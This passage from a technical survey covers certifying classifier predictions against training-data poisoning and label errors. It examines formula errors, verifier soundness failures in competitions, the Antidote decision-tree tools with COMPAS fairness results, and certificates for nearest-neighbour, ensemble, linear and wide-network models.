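The minimum is 4/9. Equation 14 gives 4/7, which is higher than the recorded share of 1/2. It subtracts one row from the class count but three from the dataset size, as if the analyst had also deleted two rows with the second label, which would raise the share. The correct denominator is N minus the number of rows deleted from the class, here 10 − 1.

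This error can produce a false certificate. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree holds seven spam messages, six legitimate ones and one newsletter. The firm's staff sent two of the spam messages and three of the legitimate ones, and up to five staff messages may be fabricated. Newsletters are not under suspicion. Under the printed formulas, the spam share is at least 5/9 and the legitimate share is at most 6/12, so a tool that used them would certify spam as the most frequent label. But if only the two staff messages marked as spam are fabricated, the clean leaf has five spam messages and six legitimate ones, so spam is not the most frequent label.

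The formula is correct when the class has at least k eligible rows, so the error is most likely to matter in small leaves. The error cannot have affected the certification rates that Meyer and colleagues report, because their targeted experiments cover only missing and flipped examples.

Equation 11, for untargeted deletions, has a milder problem. A label's share is highest when all the deleted rows have other labels, but the formula applies the full deletion budget to each of those labels separately. If three labels have counts of 4, 3 and 3 and one row may be fabricated, the formula deletes one row from each of the other two labels and gives 4/8 for the first. Only one deletion is possible, so the maximum is 4/9. The interval is still sound, but its looseness contradicts the paper's Theorem 5. With two labels, the formula is exact.

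A loose interval can still fail to certify a lead that is safe. In the file with 45 spam messages, 30 legitimate ones and 25 newsletters, spam leads by 15, so it is certain to stay ahead with up to 14 fabricated messages. Intervals from Equation 11 certify this only up to 10.

Equation 8 in the main text covers all three kinds of corruption at once, and it gives the correct 4/9 in both these test cases if the other budgets are set to zero. Replacing the two appendix formulas with it would correct both errors, although the equation can be loose when only some of the other labels' rows are eligible for deletion.

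The earlier seven-row example is supposed to show that the combined bound can be loose, but its description allows one missing example while its calculation adds two. The true minimum would be 1/8 with one missing example and 1/9 with two. Equation 8 gives exactly 1/9 in the second case, and only the appendix's version of the formula gives 0. The example therefore doesn't show that Equation 8 is loose, though the earlier case of a single row eligible for both a flip and a deletion does.

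The appendix's version fails badly in small leaves because it counts added rows twice as available for deletion, once as new rows and once as flipped ones. Suppose a leaf has five rows, two with the label, and the budgets are m = 1, l = 4 and k = 7. The formula then deletes seven rows from a file that can never have more than six, and the resulting interval runs from 8 down to −7. Equation 8 limits the deletions to recorded rows and gives the correct lower end of 0.

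The last error is in a worked example with nine applicants, five of whom have a positive label. With one missing example, the paper gives [4/10, 6/10], but its own Equation 5 gives [5/10, 6/10].

Meyer and colleagues have released their software, which may not share any errors in the paper and may have errors of its own. An enumeration can test the software directly by calling its interval function and comparing the output with the exact range.

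### Empty files and rounding

A program can wrongly certify a label even when its formula is correct. If all the rows in a leaf have the same label and all of them may be fabricated, the formula for the lower end becomes 0/0. Standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates this as "not a number", and comparisons such as "less than" or "at most" are always false for that value. A program that certifies a label unless the lower end is at most one half would therefore certify the label for a leaf that may have no genuine rows. The convention of setting the interval to [0, 1] prevents this, but the program has to apply it before dividing.

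Rounding can also produce a false certificate. Suppose a rule requires a label to have more than 70% of the rows, and the file has ten rows, eight with the label. If one label may be wrong, the lower end is exactly 7/10, so the rule might not be met. But in double-precision arithmetic, 0.8 − 0.1 is 0.7000000000000001, so a program that subtracts the shares would certify that the label has more than 70%.

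It is safer to do the subtraction with whole numbers and to compare fractions without dividing. When the denominators are positive, p/q > r/s exactly when ps > rq. In the example, the test is whether 7 × 10 > 7 × 10, which is false.

The margin rule compares only whole numbers, so it needs no division. It also handles empty files, because if the margin is greater than k, the file has more than k rows, and at least one must be genuine.

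Whole numbers are less convenient for the later steps of tree learning, which multiply and add many intervals. In those steps, a program can round every lower end down and every upper end up, which makes the intervals slightly wider but keeps them sound.

### Soundness failures in other certifiers

Such errors often get through in tools for verifying neural networks. These tools usually try to prove that a trained network gives the right answer for every input in some range, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They cover changes to the input rather than the training data, but a false proof is just as harmful in both cases.

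In a 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs of every property in one set of tests, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organizers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and explains that such errors are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answers to the most difficult problems, so a false proof looks like a correct one.

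They solve this by training networks with known counterexamples. They choose an input near a correctly classified one and train the network to misclassify it, while also training the network to resist the usual methods of searching for errors. They keep only the counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find, including an attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each. This leaves 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any tool that reports a proof that one of these networks is correct around such an input must have a bug.

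Three of the four tools tested made such claims. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 19 of 20 counterexamples in one type of network and for all ten in another. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. The other two tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces small patches of values with their averages. Both used the same software library, which assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap and returned wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

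α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on the same faulty code, so their agreement was weak evidence. Two programs for class proportions that both copy Equation 14 from the paper could likewise agree because they share an error. An enumeration written from the definitions of the three faults, without looking at the formulas, is a more independent check.

The results also show that a failed search proves little. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this, the counterexamples were very close to inputs the network classifies correctly, so an attack could easily miss them. For class proportions, we can avoid this problem because we know where the extreme cases are and can test them directly.

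Zhou and colleagues mix in ordinary test cases so that developers can't assume every proof is false. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a version in which every case has a counterexample. Errors are easy to recognize in this version because any claimed proof is wrong, but a tool could pass by never claiming a proof on these networks.

Errors were still common in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of 13 tools with at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. An early prototype had 955 such results, NeuralSAT had 94 and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. These totals combine false proofs with failed counterexamples. They may also miss some false proofs, because the organizers accept a claimed proof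 unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

The competition also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output met them only to within 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the organizers did not use that counterexample to penalize tools that claimed a proof.

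### Automated proofs of a certifier's rules

Singh and colleagues check a certifier's mathematical rules before anyone uses them. Each rule takes bounds on the inputs of an operation in the network and computes bounds on its output. The rule is sound if the output is within its bounds whenever the inputs are within theirs. This has to hold in every network, so their system, ProveSound, represents the relevant part of an arbitrary network with symbols. It then uses a solver called Z3 to check whether any values could break the rule.

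ProveSound proved the rules sound, in about 0.2 to 5.3 seconds each, for a range of certifiers and operations that earlier work had not covered. When Singh and colleagues inserted random bugs into these rules, ProveSound found each one in less than a second. However, random bugs may be easier to find than experts' mistakes.

The proofs apply only to layers up to a chosen size, which was 2,048 neurons in the main tests of the most common type of layer and ten inputs for pooling. Singh and colleagues leave out rules for some smooth functions because there may be no algorithm that can decide whether those rules are sound. ProveSound checks a rule as written in a special language, not the software that carries it out, so it could have proved a correct rule for average pooling while the library kept using the wrong one.

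The formulas for class proportions lead to the same type of problem, which involves comparing products of real numbers. An algorithm can always solve such problems, but its worst-case running time grows extremely fast with their size. The untargeted combined formula has only eleven variables: c, N, the three budgets and the six numbers of changed rows.

A tool can also supply a proof with every result, so that users can check it without trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing methods work only with particular verifiers. For a majority vote, such a proof fits on one line, because anyone who knows the margin and the budgets can check the margin rule by hand.

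## Experiments with decision trees

A bound on the class proportion in a decision tree's leaf can determine the leaf's prediction only if the same rows always reach that leaf. But tree learners also use class proportions to choose the splits that sort rows into leaves, so faults in the data can change which rows reach each leaf. Two tools, Antidote and its extension Antidote-P, account for the effects of faults on both the splits and the leaf predictions.

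### How a learner chooses its questions

The learner looks for the question that best separates the labels. It measures how mixed a set of rows is by Gini impurity, the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, where p is the proportion of rows with each label. The impurity is 0 when all the rows have the same label. With two labels, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally common. To score a question, the learner multiplies the impurity on each side by the number of rows there and adds the two results. It chooses the question with the lowest score, then repeats the process on each side until the tree reaches a set depth.

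With two labels, a side with s rows of one label and o of the other adds 2so/(s + o) to the cost.

The leaf with seven white points and two black ones comes from a toy dataset of 13 points on a number line, which Drews and colleagues use to introduce Antidote. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. The question "is the number at most 10?" puts seven white and two black points on one side and four black points on the other, so its score is 28/9 + 0, or about 3.11. The question "at most 11?" scores 4.2 (the paper prints 3.2), and "at most 4?" scores 6.4. The learner picks the first question because it has the lowest score, and labels a new point at 5 white.

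### Running the learner on intervals

Antidote handles fabricated examples only. It relies on abstract interpretation, a way of analysing a program by running it once on a description of many possible inputs. Here the description consists of the recorded rows and the budget k. To find out whether a prediction could change, Antidote takes these steps:

1. For each question, split the rows into two sides and give each side a budget of k, or its number of rows if that is smaller.
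2. Compute an interval for each class proportion on each side, then use interval arithmetic to get intervals for the impurity and the cost.
3. Find the smallest upper end of any cost interval, and keep every question whose lower end is no higher than that.
4. Follow the new case through each question kept, and repeat from step 1 on the rows that remain, up to the tree's depth.
5. Certify the prediction if the same label is sure to win in every leaf that the case could reach.

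Step 3 never discards a question that the learner might choose. Let U be the smallest upper end. In any possible dataset, the question with that upper end scores at most U. The best question has the lowest score, so its lower end can't be above U.

Antidote also saves work by building only the branches that the new case could follow.

If the toy learner always uses the test "at most 10?" and up to two points may be fabricated, the proportion of white points in the leaf lies between 5/7 and 1, so white remains the majority. It remains to show that the learner could not choose a different test, and interval arithmetic makes this difficult.

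### Tight proportions, loose costs

The intervals for the class proportions are tight, but the calculations that follow lose much of this precision. With five flips, for example, the spam share lies in [0.55, 0.65], so the other label's share lies in [0.35, 0.45]. Interval arithmetic multiplies the lower ends together and the upper ends together, then doubles the results because there are two labels. This puts the impurity in [0.385, 0.585]. But the two shares must add up to 1, so the true range is [0.455, 0.495]. The computed interval is five times as wide and includes values above 0.5, which are impossible with two labels.

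Two further losses occur in the cost. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between a side's size and its proportions, and each side gets the full budget although the two sides share it. These losses are enough to defeat the toy example when just one of the 13 points may be fabricated:

| Question | Recorded cost | True range of the cost | Range by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10? | 3.11 | 1.75 to 3.11 | 1.50 to 3.94 |
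| At most 4? | 6.40 | 5.50 to 6.40 | 3.57 to 8.97 |

The computed ranges overlap even though the true ones are far apart, so step 3 keeps both questions. The question "at most 4?" puts a new point at 5 in a group of four white and four black points, which is a tie. Antidote therefore can't certify under the published rules that 5 stays white, although Drews and colleagues note that "at most 10?" remains a best question no matter which two points are removed.

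A better formula would fix this example. The expression 2so/(s + o) rises with both s and o, so deletions can only lower it, and they lower it most when they remove the rarer label. These facts give the exact range for each side. Even if each side still gets the full budget, the cost of "at most 4?" is then at least 4.93, so the tool can rule out that question and certify the prediction. Meyer and colleagues, who built Antidote-P, suggest as future work replacing intervals with a more precise representation.

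Precision also depends on how the tool handles the results when it keeps several questions. Suppose it has the nine points up to 10, of which one may be fabricated, and must follow a new point at 4 through both "at most 3?" and "at most 4?". Each question leaves five points with a budget of one. The simpler version of Antidote merges the two results into a single description, which is all nine points with a budget of five. The more precise version keeps the two results separate, which takes more time and memory.

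### Antidote on handwritten digits

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets. The two largest are versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, restricted to 13,007 training images of ones and sevens. For each test image, they first allowed for at most one fabricated example, then kept doubling that limit until the proof failed, ran out of memory or took more than an hour.

In the most striking result, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that every possible tree would label a picture of a seven correctly even if 192 of the training images, about 1.5%, were fabricated. Checking the possible datasets one at a time would have required training about 10^432 trees. This image was unusually easy to certify. With trees of depth 2 and up to 64 fabricated training images, about 0.5%, Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images and took about 800 seconds per image on average.

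Those results are for greyscale images. In a black-and-white version, at depth 3 with a budget of 64, keeping the results for several questions separate certified 52 of 100 images, while merging them certified 15. Keeping them separate took an average of 32 seconds and 1,650 MB of memory, compared with 0.7 seconds and 150 MB for merging. Its running time also rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 933 seconds at depth 4.

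Greyscale images are harder because the learner can split each pixel's brightness at many thresholds. It places each threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data, so removing a row can create a new threshold. Drews and colleagues treat all the thresholds in the gap between two values as a single split, but at depth 3 every greyscale test still ran out of time with a budget of only 0.05%.

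Deeper trees are sometimes easier to certify. On Iris, a dataset of three flower species, almost no predictions can be certified at depth 1 because one leaf is split evenly between two species, so a single fabricated training example could decide which one the leaf predicts. At depth 2, the tree separates the two species, which makes its predictions more stable.

### Antidote-P and its certification rates

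Antidote-P covers all three kinds of corruption, including targeted corruption. It uses the combined formula for the class proportions and keeps the results of different questions separate. Missing rows need one adjustment, because a restored row falls on a given side of a question only if it meets the condition for that side.

Meyer and colleagues ran it on COMPAS (4,629 training rows), Drug Consumption (1,262 rows) and Adult Income (32,561 rows), where the task is to predict whether people have high incomes. They stopped deepening a tree once another level would improve its accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The Adult Income tree had depth 2 and an accuracy of 83%. The other two had depth 1, with accuracies of 64% for COMPAS and 76% for Drug Consumption.

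The table shows the percentage of test cases certified for each budget. The budget is a percentage of the training rows. A dash marks tests that needed more than 96 GB of memory.

| Dataset and fault | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, flipped | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, missing | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Adult Income, flipped | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
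| Adult Income, missing | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Drug Consumption, flipped | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| Drug Consumption, missing | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

(The paper's text gives 98.8% for missing rows on Adult Income at 0.05%. In its results table, that rate belongs to a targeted test in which only some women's records can be missing.)

On COMPAS, the rate falls from 81.9% when about two labels may be wrong to 3.0% when about 46 may be. Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the labels separate. Labels separate worst on COMPAS, where the best first split scores 0.45 per row (lower is better), compared with 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.30 on Adult Income.

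Antidote-P certifies only 3% of the COMPAS test cases, and much of the shortfall must come from uncertainty about the question, because the votes in the leaves can't explain such a low rate. Suppose the tree is about as accurate on the training data as on the test data. Its correct votes then outnumber its wrong ones by about 28% of 4,629 rows, or roughly 1,300, which is the sum of the two leaves' margins. By the margin rule, 46 flips can overturn a margin of at most 92. If one leaf's margin is that small, the other's is about 1,200, and that leaf holds at least a quarter of the rows. With the question fixed, at least a quarter of the test cases should therefore be certifiable.

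*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) makes the same distinction for random label noise. It separates the variation in predictions when the tree's structure stays fixed (leaf regret) from the variation when the structure changes (structural regret). Both are statistical averages, so they can't certify a prediction, but they could show which of the two problems is worse for a given dataset.

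Flips do more damage than missing rows for the same budget. But each flip amounts to two changes, so it is fairer to compare flips with twice as many missing rows. On COMPAS, flip budgets of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% give rates of 81.9%, 71.5% and 47.8%, while missing-data budgets twice as large give 81.9%, 52.9% and 45.3%. Missing rows do at least as much damage on this basis, probably because they also make the size of each side uncertain.

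A certified prediction can still be wrong. The COMPAS tree misclassifies about 36% of people, and a certificate for a misclassified person only shows that training on any of the possible datasets would lead to the same mistake.

### Depth, time and memory

Certification rates fall quickly as trees get deeper. If a question divides the rows into two equal halves, a budget of 0.1% of the file becomes 0.2% of each half, because all of the faults could be on either side. A second level of questions doubles the percentage again. The table gives the rates for flips:

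| Dataset and budget | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 0.1% | 71.5 | 51.5 | 34.0 |
| COMPAS, 0.5% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Drug Consumption, 0.1% | 94.5 | 83.8 | 8.5 |
| Drug Consumption, 0.5% | 85.1 | 27.5 | 0.5 |

On these two datasets, increasing the tree depth from 1 to 2 improves accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a user who cares about certificates has good reason to keep the shallower tree.

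Time and memory grow roughly exponentially with the budget. Checking flips for one person in Adult Income takes 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB with a budget of 0.1%, 810 seconds and 9.7 GB with 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 GB with 0.6%. The other datasets usually need less than a tenth of a second per person. Adult Income takes longer mainly because its 22,100 distinct feature values allow many more possible questions than the 219 in Drug Consumption or the 53 in COMPAS.

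### Differences between groups, and the choice of target

On COMPAS, when up to 0.4% of the labels may be wrong, Antidote-P certifies 50.4% of White women and 38.8% of White men, but no Black people. Meyer and colleagues point out that the same first question is best for every group, but that it separates the labels better for White women (a score of 0.41 per row, where lower is better) than for Black people (0.46).

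A question about race may also be part of the explanation. A tree of depth 1 treats two people differently only if they answer its one question differently, and Black and White defendants surely overlap in age and criminal record. A rate of exactly zero for one race therefore suggests that a question about race was among those Antidote-P could not rule out. If so, a more precise calculation of costs might narrow the gap.

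Meyer and colleagues also test the case where only one kind of label can be wrong. If the suspect labels are those of Black people recorded as reoffending, which could reflect heavier policing, the certification rate at a flip budget of 0.4% rises from 20.6% to 50.5%. At budgets of 0.1% and 0.2%, the rates are 81.9% and 71.5%, the same as the rates at half those budgets when any label can be wrong. This fits the formulas, since allowing flips in only one direction halves the width of the interval.

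The choice of target also changes who benefits. With Black people's positive labels under suspicion, the rates for the different groups are similar at moderate budgets. But from 1.1% up to at least 10.8%, Antidote-P certifies 32.9% of White people and no Black people. If the suspect labels are instead those of White people recorded as not reoffending, the gap almost disappears and Black men have the highest rate of any group. Both targets describe unequal policing, one as too many convictions of Black people and the other as too few of White people. An auditor who reports only one of them could give a very misleading picture of which predictions are reliable. (How many of the labels in COMPAS are actually wrong is a separate question, which observations of real datasets address.)

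The gaps on Adult Income are much smaller, with a rate for Black men about five percentage points below those of the other groups.

### What random retraining can settle

When Antidote-P fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may be unstable, or the intervals may be too loose. To tell these apart, Meyer and colleagues randomly chose 100 people from the COMPAS test data. For each of four flip budgets, they generated 10,000 altered training sets, trained a tree on each, and checked whether anyone's prediction changed. Any such change is a counterexample that proves the prediction isn't robust.

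They found counterexamples for 4 people with a budget of 0.5%, 15 with 1%, 27 with 2% and 32 with 3%. Most cases remained undecided:

| Flip budget | Certified | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.3% | 4% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 15% | 82.0% |
| 3% | 0% | 32% | 68.0% |

The certified percentages come from the whole test set and the counterexamples from the sample of 100, so the last column is approximate.

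With the 3% budget, the search found counterexamples for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men in the sample, but for fewer than 30% of the White women and White men. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence that the differences between groups come from the data and not just from loose intervals. The result supports a real difference in stability, but the groups within the sample of 100 are small, and the gap is much smaller than the one between 50.4% and zero.

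Random flips are a weak test because many of them cancel out or don't affect which question the tree chooses. A stronger search would pick a rival question that changes the prediction, make the label flips that most favour it over the recorded question, and retrain the tree to check the prediction.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, developed a directed attack of this kind. For any one question in the tree, there are only four kinds of flip, because a row has one of two labels and falls on one of two sides. The attack calculates which flips would leave each question unchanged, so it retrains only the part of the tree below the first question that changes. At each step, it flips the label that lowers accuracy most. With at most 10% of the labels flipped, it reduced the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.92 to 0.70 on a dataset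 of spam and legitimate email. The attack is designed to lower overall accuracy, so it would need a different goal to determine whether one person's prediction can change.

### Forests and later work

People often use random forests, which train many trees on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting. Experiments have given different results on how well forests withstand wrong labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 5% to 20% of the labels lowered a forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. A linear classifier lost 2.75 points on MNIST with 5% flipped. But in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong.

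Even the more favourable result doesn't show that individual predictions are safe. Accuracy can stay the same while some predictions become wrong and others become right. These experiments also measure the effect of the flips the researchers made, while a certificate has to cover the worst ones.

Calzavara and colleagues cite two earlier papers on verifying decision trees against poisoning, and know of no robust training method designed for tree ensembles. Other researchers have applied the idea of training on all possible datasets at once to different kinds of model. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) does so for linear models, using zonotopes instead of intervals. Zonotopes are geometric shapes that can record how several uncertain quantities vary together, information that interval arithmetic loses when it computes Gini impurity. The paper names the work by Meyer and colleagues as the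 closest for decision trees. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), derives guarantees for models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks.

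## Poisoning certificates for other learners

Antidote-P has to track every split that a decision tree might use, because class proportions determine the splits as well as the predictions. Learners that take a vote among a known set of rows or models are easier to certify, because the bounds on a class proportion apply directly to the vote. In linear models and neural networks, some examples affect the model more than others, so it also matters which labels are wrong.

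### Nearest neighbours

Let h be the number of neighbours that vote in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Flipping labels doesn't change the distances, so the bounds are the same as for a leaf with h rows. Deletions are more complicated because the next closest row replaces each deleted neighbour.

Suppose h = 7 and the nine closest messages, starting with the nearest, are spam, spam, legitimate, spam, spam, legitimate, spam, legitimate and legitimate. The vote is five to two for spam. If two of the spam neighbours are fabricated and deleted, the last two messages take their places and the vote becomes four to three for legitimate mail. In a leaf with the same seven rows, nothing would replace them, and spam would still win by three to two.

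After at most k deletions, the h closest surviving rows are all among the h + k closest recorded rows. The interval for the vote share is therefore the earlier fabricated-data interval for a leaf that holds those h + k rows. In the example, c = 5, N = 9 and k = 2, which gives 3/7 to 5/7. The analyst can reach either end by deleting two spam messages or two legitimate ones.

If up to m rows are missing, where m is less than h, they might all be closer to the new case than any recorded row and so displace m of its h nearest recorded neighbours. Only the h − m closest recorded rows are sure to keep their votes, and the missing-data formula applies to those. With m = 2, four of the five closest messages are spam, so the spam share lies between 4/7 and 6/7, and spam keeps its majority. When all three faults are possible, the combined formula applies to the h + k − m closest rows.

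For fabricated rows, this agrees with the worst-case test in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*. Jia and colleagues also published certificates for nearest neighbours in 2022, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* lists among the few poisoning certificates that use knowledge of how a particular learner works.

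A cruder rule uses only the vote. Adding, deleting or altering one training row changes at most one of the h neighbours, so the prediction is safe if the winner's margin is more than twice the number of corrupted rows. In the example the margin is 3, so this rule allows for only one corrupted row, although the list of neighbours shows that two missing rows would also be harmless.

All of this assumes that h is fixed. People often choose h by testing several values on the training data, so faults in that data could change the choice. A complete certificate has to cover every value of h that the learner might pick.

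### Votes among many models

Levine and Feizi train models on separate parts of the data and have them vote, which makes almost any learner behave like a simple vote. A corrupted example can affect only the models trained on the parts that contain it.

The division must also resist corruption. If somebody cut a file into consecutive blocks of 100 rows, deleting the first row would shift every later row and could change all the models. For label flips, Levine and Feizi sort the examples without looking at the labels, so a flip stays in one part and changes at most one vote. If the label helped to decide the part, a flip could move an example to another part and change two votes, which is why their more general certificate counts a flip as two changes.

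Suppose 25 models vote on a message. Thirteen say spam, seven say legitimate and five say newsletter, and a tie between spam and legitimate mail goes to legitimate. The certificate is

(13 − 7 − 1)/2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2.

Three flips could move three votes from spam to legitimate mail, which would tie the vote at ten each and change the prediction. If ties went to spam, the certificate would be (13 − 7)/2 = 3.

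This is the margin rule applied to models instead of rows. It assumes that one wrong label is enough to change any model's vote, so it is loose when votes are harder to change. A tighter bound requires knowing how many label flips each model can withstand.

### When labels have different weights

For linear regression, the answer can be exact. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, consider ordinary least squares, which predicts a number such as a salary. Let X be the table of features, y the list of recorded labels and x the new case. The prediction is

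z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The weights z depend on the features but not the labels, so they stay fixed if only labels can be wrong. Each label's largest possible effect on the prediction is then its weight times the largest error allowed. The highest possible prediction is the recorded prediction plus the largest of these effects, up to the budget.

For example, if the labels are 3 and 4 and the weights are −1 and 2, the prediction is 5. If one label may be off by up to 1, changing the first label moves the prediction by at most 1 and changing the second moves it by at most 2, so the prediction lies between 3 and 7.

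A class proportion is the special case in which the model has no features apart from a constant. Every weight is then 1/N, and with labels of 0 and 1 the prediction is c/N. Changing l labels moves it by at most l/N, which gives the interval for flips. The method doesn't cover missing or fabricated rows, because they change X and therefore all the weights.

Meyer and colleagues also allow targeted errors, such as women's salaries that are up to $2,000 too low while men's are correct. They offer a faster method for checking many cases, which computes one interval for each model coefficient and reuses these intervals for every case. It is sound but can fail to certify a safe prediction. They find that linear models often withstand label errors, but that on some datasets certain kinds of error make many predictions unreliable.

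### Neural networks as weighted counts

Training a neural network is much harder to analyse, because one changed label can affect every later step. Exact certificates rely on a simplification. As a network's layers get wider, its training comes to match that of a kernel method, which predicts by comparing the new case with each training example. It compares them using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one example changes the network's output for another.

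With one common training objective, the matching kernel method is a support vector machine. It gives each training example i a weight αᵢ between 0 and a chosen limit C. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of

α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + αₙyₙQₙ,

where Qᵢ is the kernel's value for example i and the new case. The difficulty is that the weights come from training, so flipping a label can change all of them. The first exact certificate of this kind, LabelCert (Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025), writes the labels and the conditions for optimal weights into one large integer program. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, this works for only a few hundred training examples.

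The same paper presents a much faster method, ScaLabelCert, which depends on choosing a small C. Each training example has a sum of absolute kernel values between it and all the training examples. If none of these sums exceeds 1/C, the training objective keeps improving as any weight rises to its limit, whatever the labels are. Every weight then equals C, and the prediction depends only on the sum of the yᵢQᵢ, a weighted count of the labels.

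The fewest flips that change a prediction can be found by sorting the training examples from most to least supportive of it and flipping their labels in that order until the sign of the total changes. Suppose five examples contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 to the predicted label, for a total of 0.9. Flipping the first example reduces the total by 1.0, to −0.1, so one wrong label changes the prediction. If the examples had equal weight, the vote would be four to one, and no single flip could overturn it.

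With three or more labels, the best flip doesn't always take a row from the leader. Changing a row with a kernel value of 2 from the leader's label to the rival's closes the gap by 4, because the leader loses 2 and the rival gains 2. Changing a third-class row with a kernel value of 5 to the rival's label closes it by 5. The greedy method still gives the exact answer if it ranks rows by how much relabeling them closes the gap, which takes little more than sorting the training data once for each rival.

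Checking whether label flips can change the prediction stays computationally easy because the analyst only needs to know whether any rival label can overtake the leader. If a third label overtakes both the leader and the rival being checked, the prediction has still changed. Finding the fewest flips that make one particular label win, however, is NP-hard.

These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a finite network whose narrowest layer has width w differs from the infinite network's by the order of (ln w)/√w, with high probability, so a certificate for the infinite version doesn't prove anything about a particular finite one. The CIFAR-10 tests also use a simple network, with one linear hidden layer, whose inputs are features that a separate model extracted from the unlabeled images. Extracting features this way is reasonable if only labels can be wrong,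 but fabricated images could corrupt the features too.

### Does dividing the data help?

ScaLabelCert can also improve the certificates for votes among models. A second method from the same paper, EnsembleCert, finds how many label flips it would take to make each model vote for each label, then looks for the combination with the fewest total flips that changes the overall result.

Suppose four of five models vote spam and one votes legitimate, and changing the four spam votes takes 1, 3, 6 and 8 label flips respectively. Two of those votes must change for legitimate to win, which takes at least 1 + 3 = 4 flips. The prediction is therefore safe with up to three flipped labels, while Levine and Feizi's rule certifies it against only one.

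With more than two labels, moving a vote from the leader to a third label may take less poisoning, although it closes the gap by one vote instead of two. Choosing the best mixture is a version of the knapsack problem that can be solved here in time that grows with the square of the number of models. The count for each model and label is NP-hard to compute exactly when there are three or more labels, so EnsembleCert uses lower and upper bounds on it. In the experiments, the resulting bounds on the certificate nearly coincided.

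The table shows results for two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images of objects and animals) and MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits). The models are wide networks trained with a regression objective and strong regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels. The median is the number of label flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand.

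| Dataset | Number of models | Median certified flips | Share of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 219 | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 173 | 0.35% |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 0.59% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 82 | 0.14% |

More models gave weaker certificates in these tests, the opposite of what one would expect from Levine and Feizi's rule. That rule can certify at most half as many flips as there are models, so adding models raises the limit. But each model then trains on fewer examples, and eventually a single flip is enough to change its vote. With very weak regularization on CIFAR-10, however, one flip could often change a model's vote even when there were few models, and the median certificate rose almost in proportion to the number of models.

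Using a single model for all the data did better still. On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained as a support vector machine kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set, while Levine and Feizi's own experiments certified no image beyond 500. On MNIST restricted to ones and sevens, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble had fallen to zero. (Certified accuracy is the share of test cases for which the prediction is both correct and certified.)

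So division is useful mainly when nobody can analyse the individual models, or when they are easy to change. It is also one of the few options for additions and deletions, which ScaLabelCert doesn't cover.

### Linear classifiers when the learner is unknown

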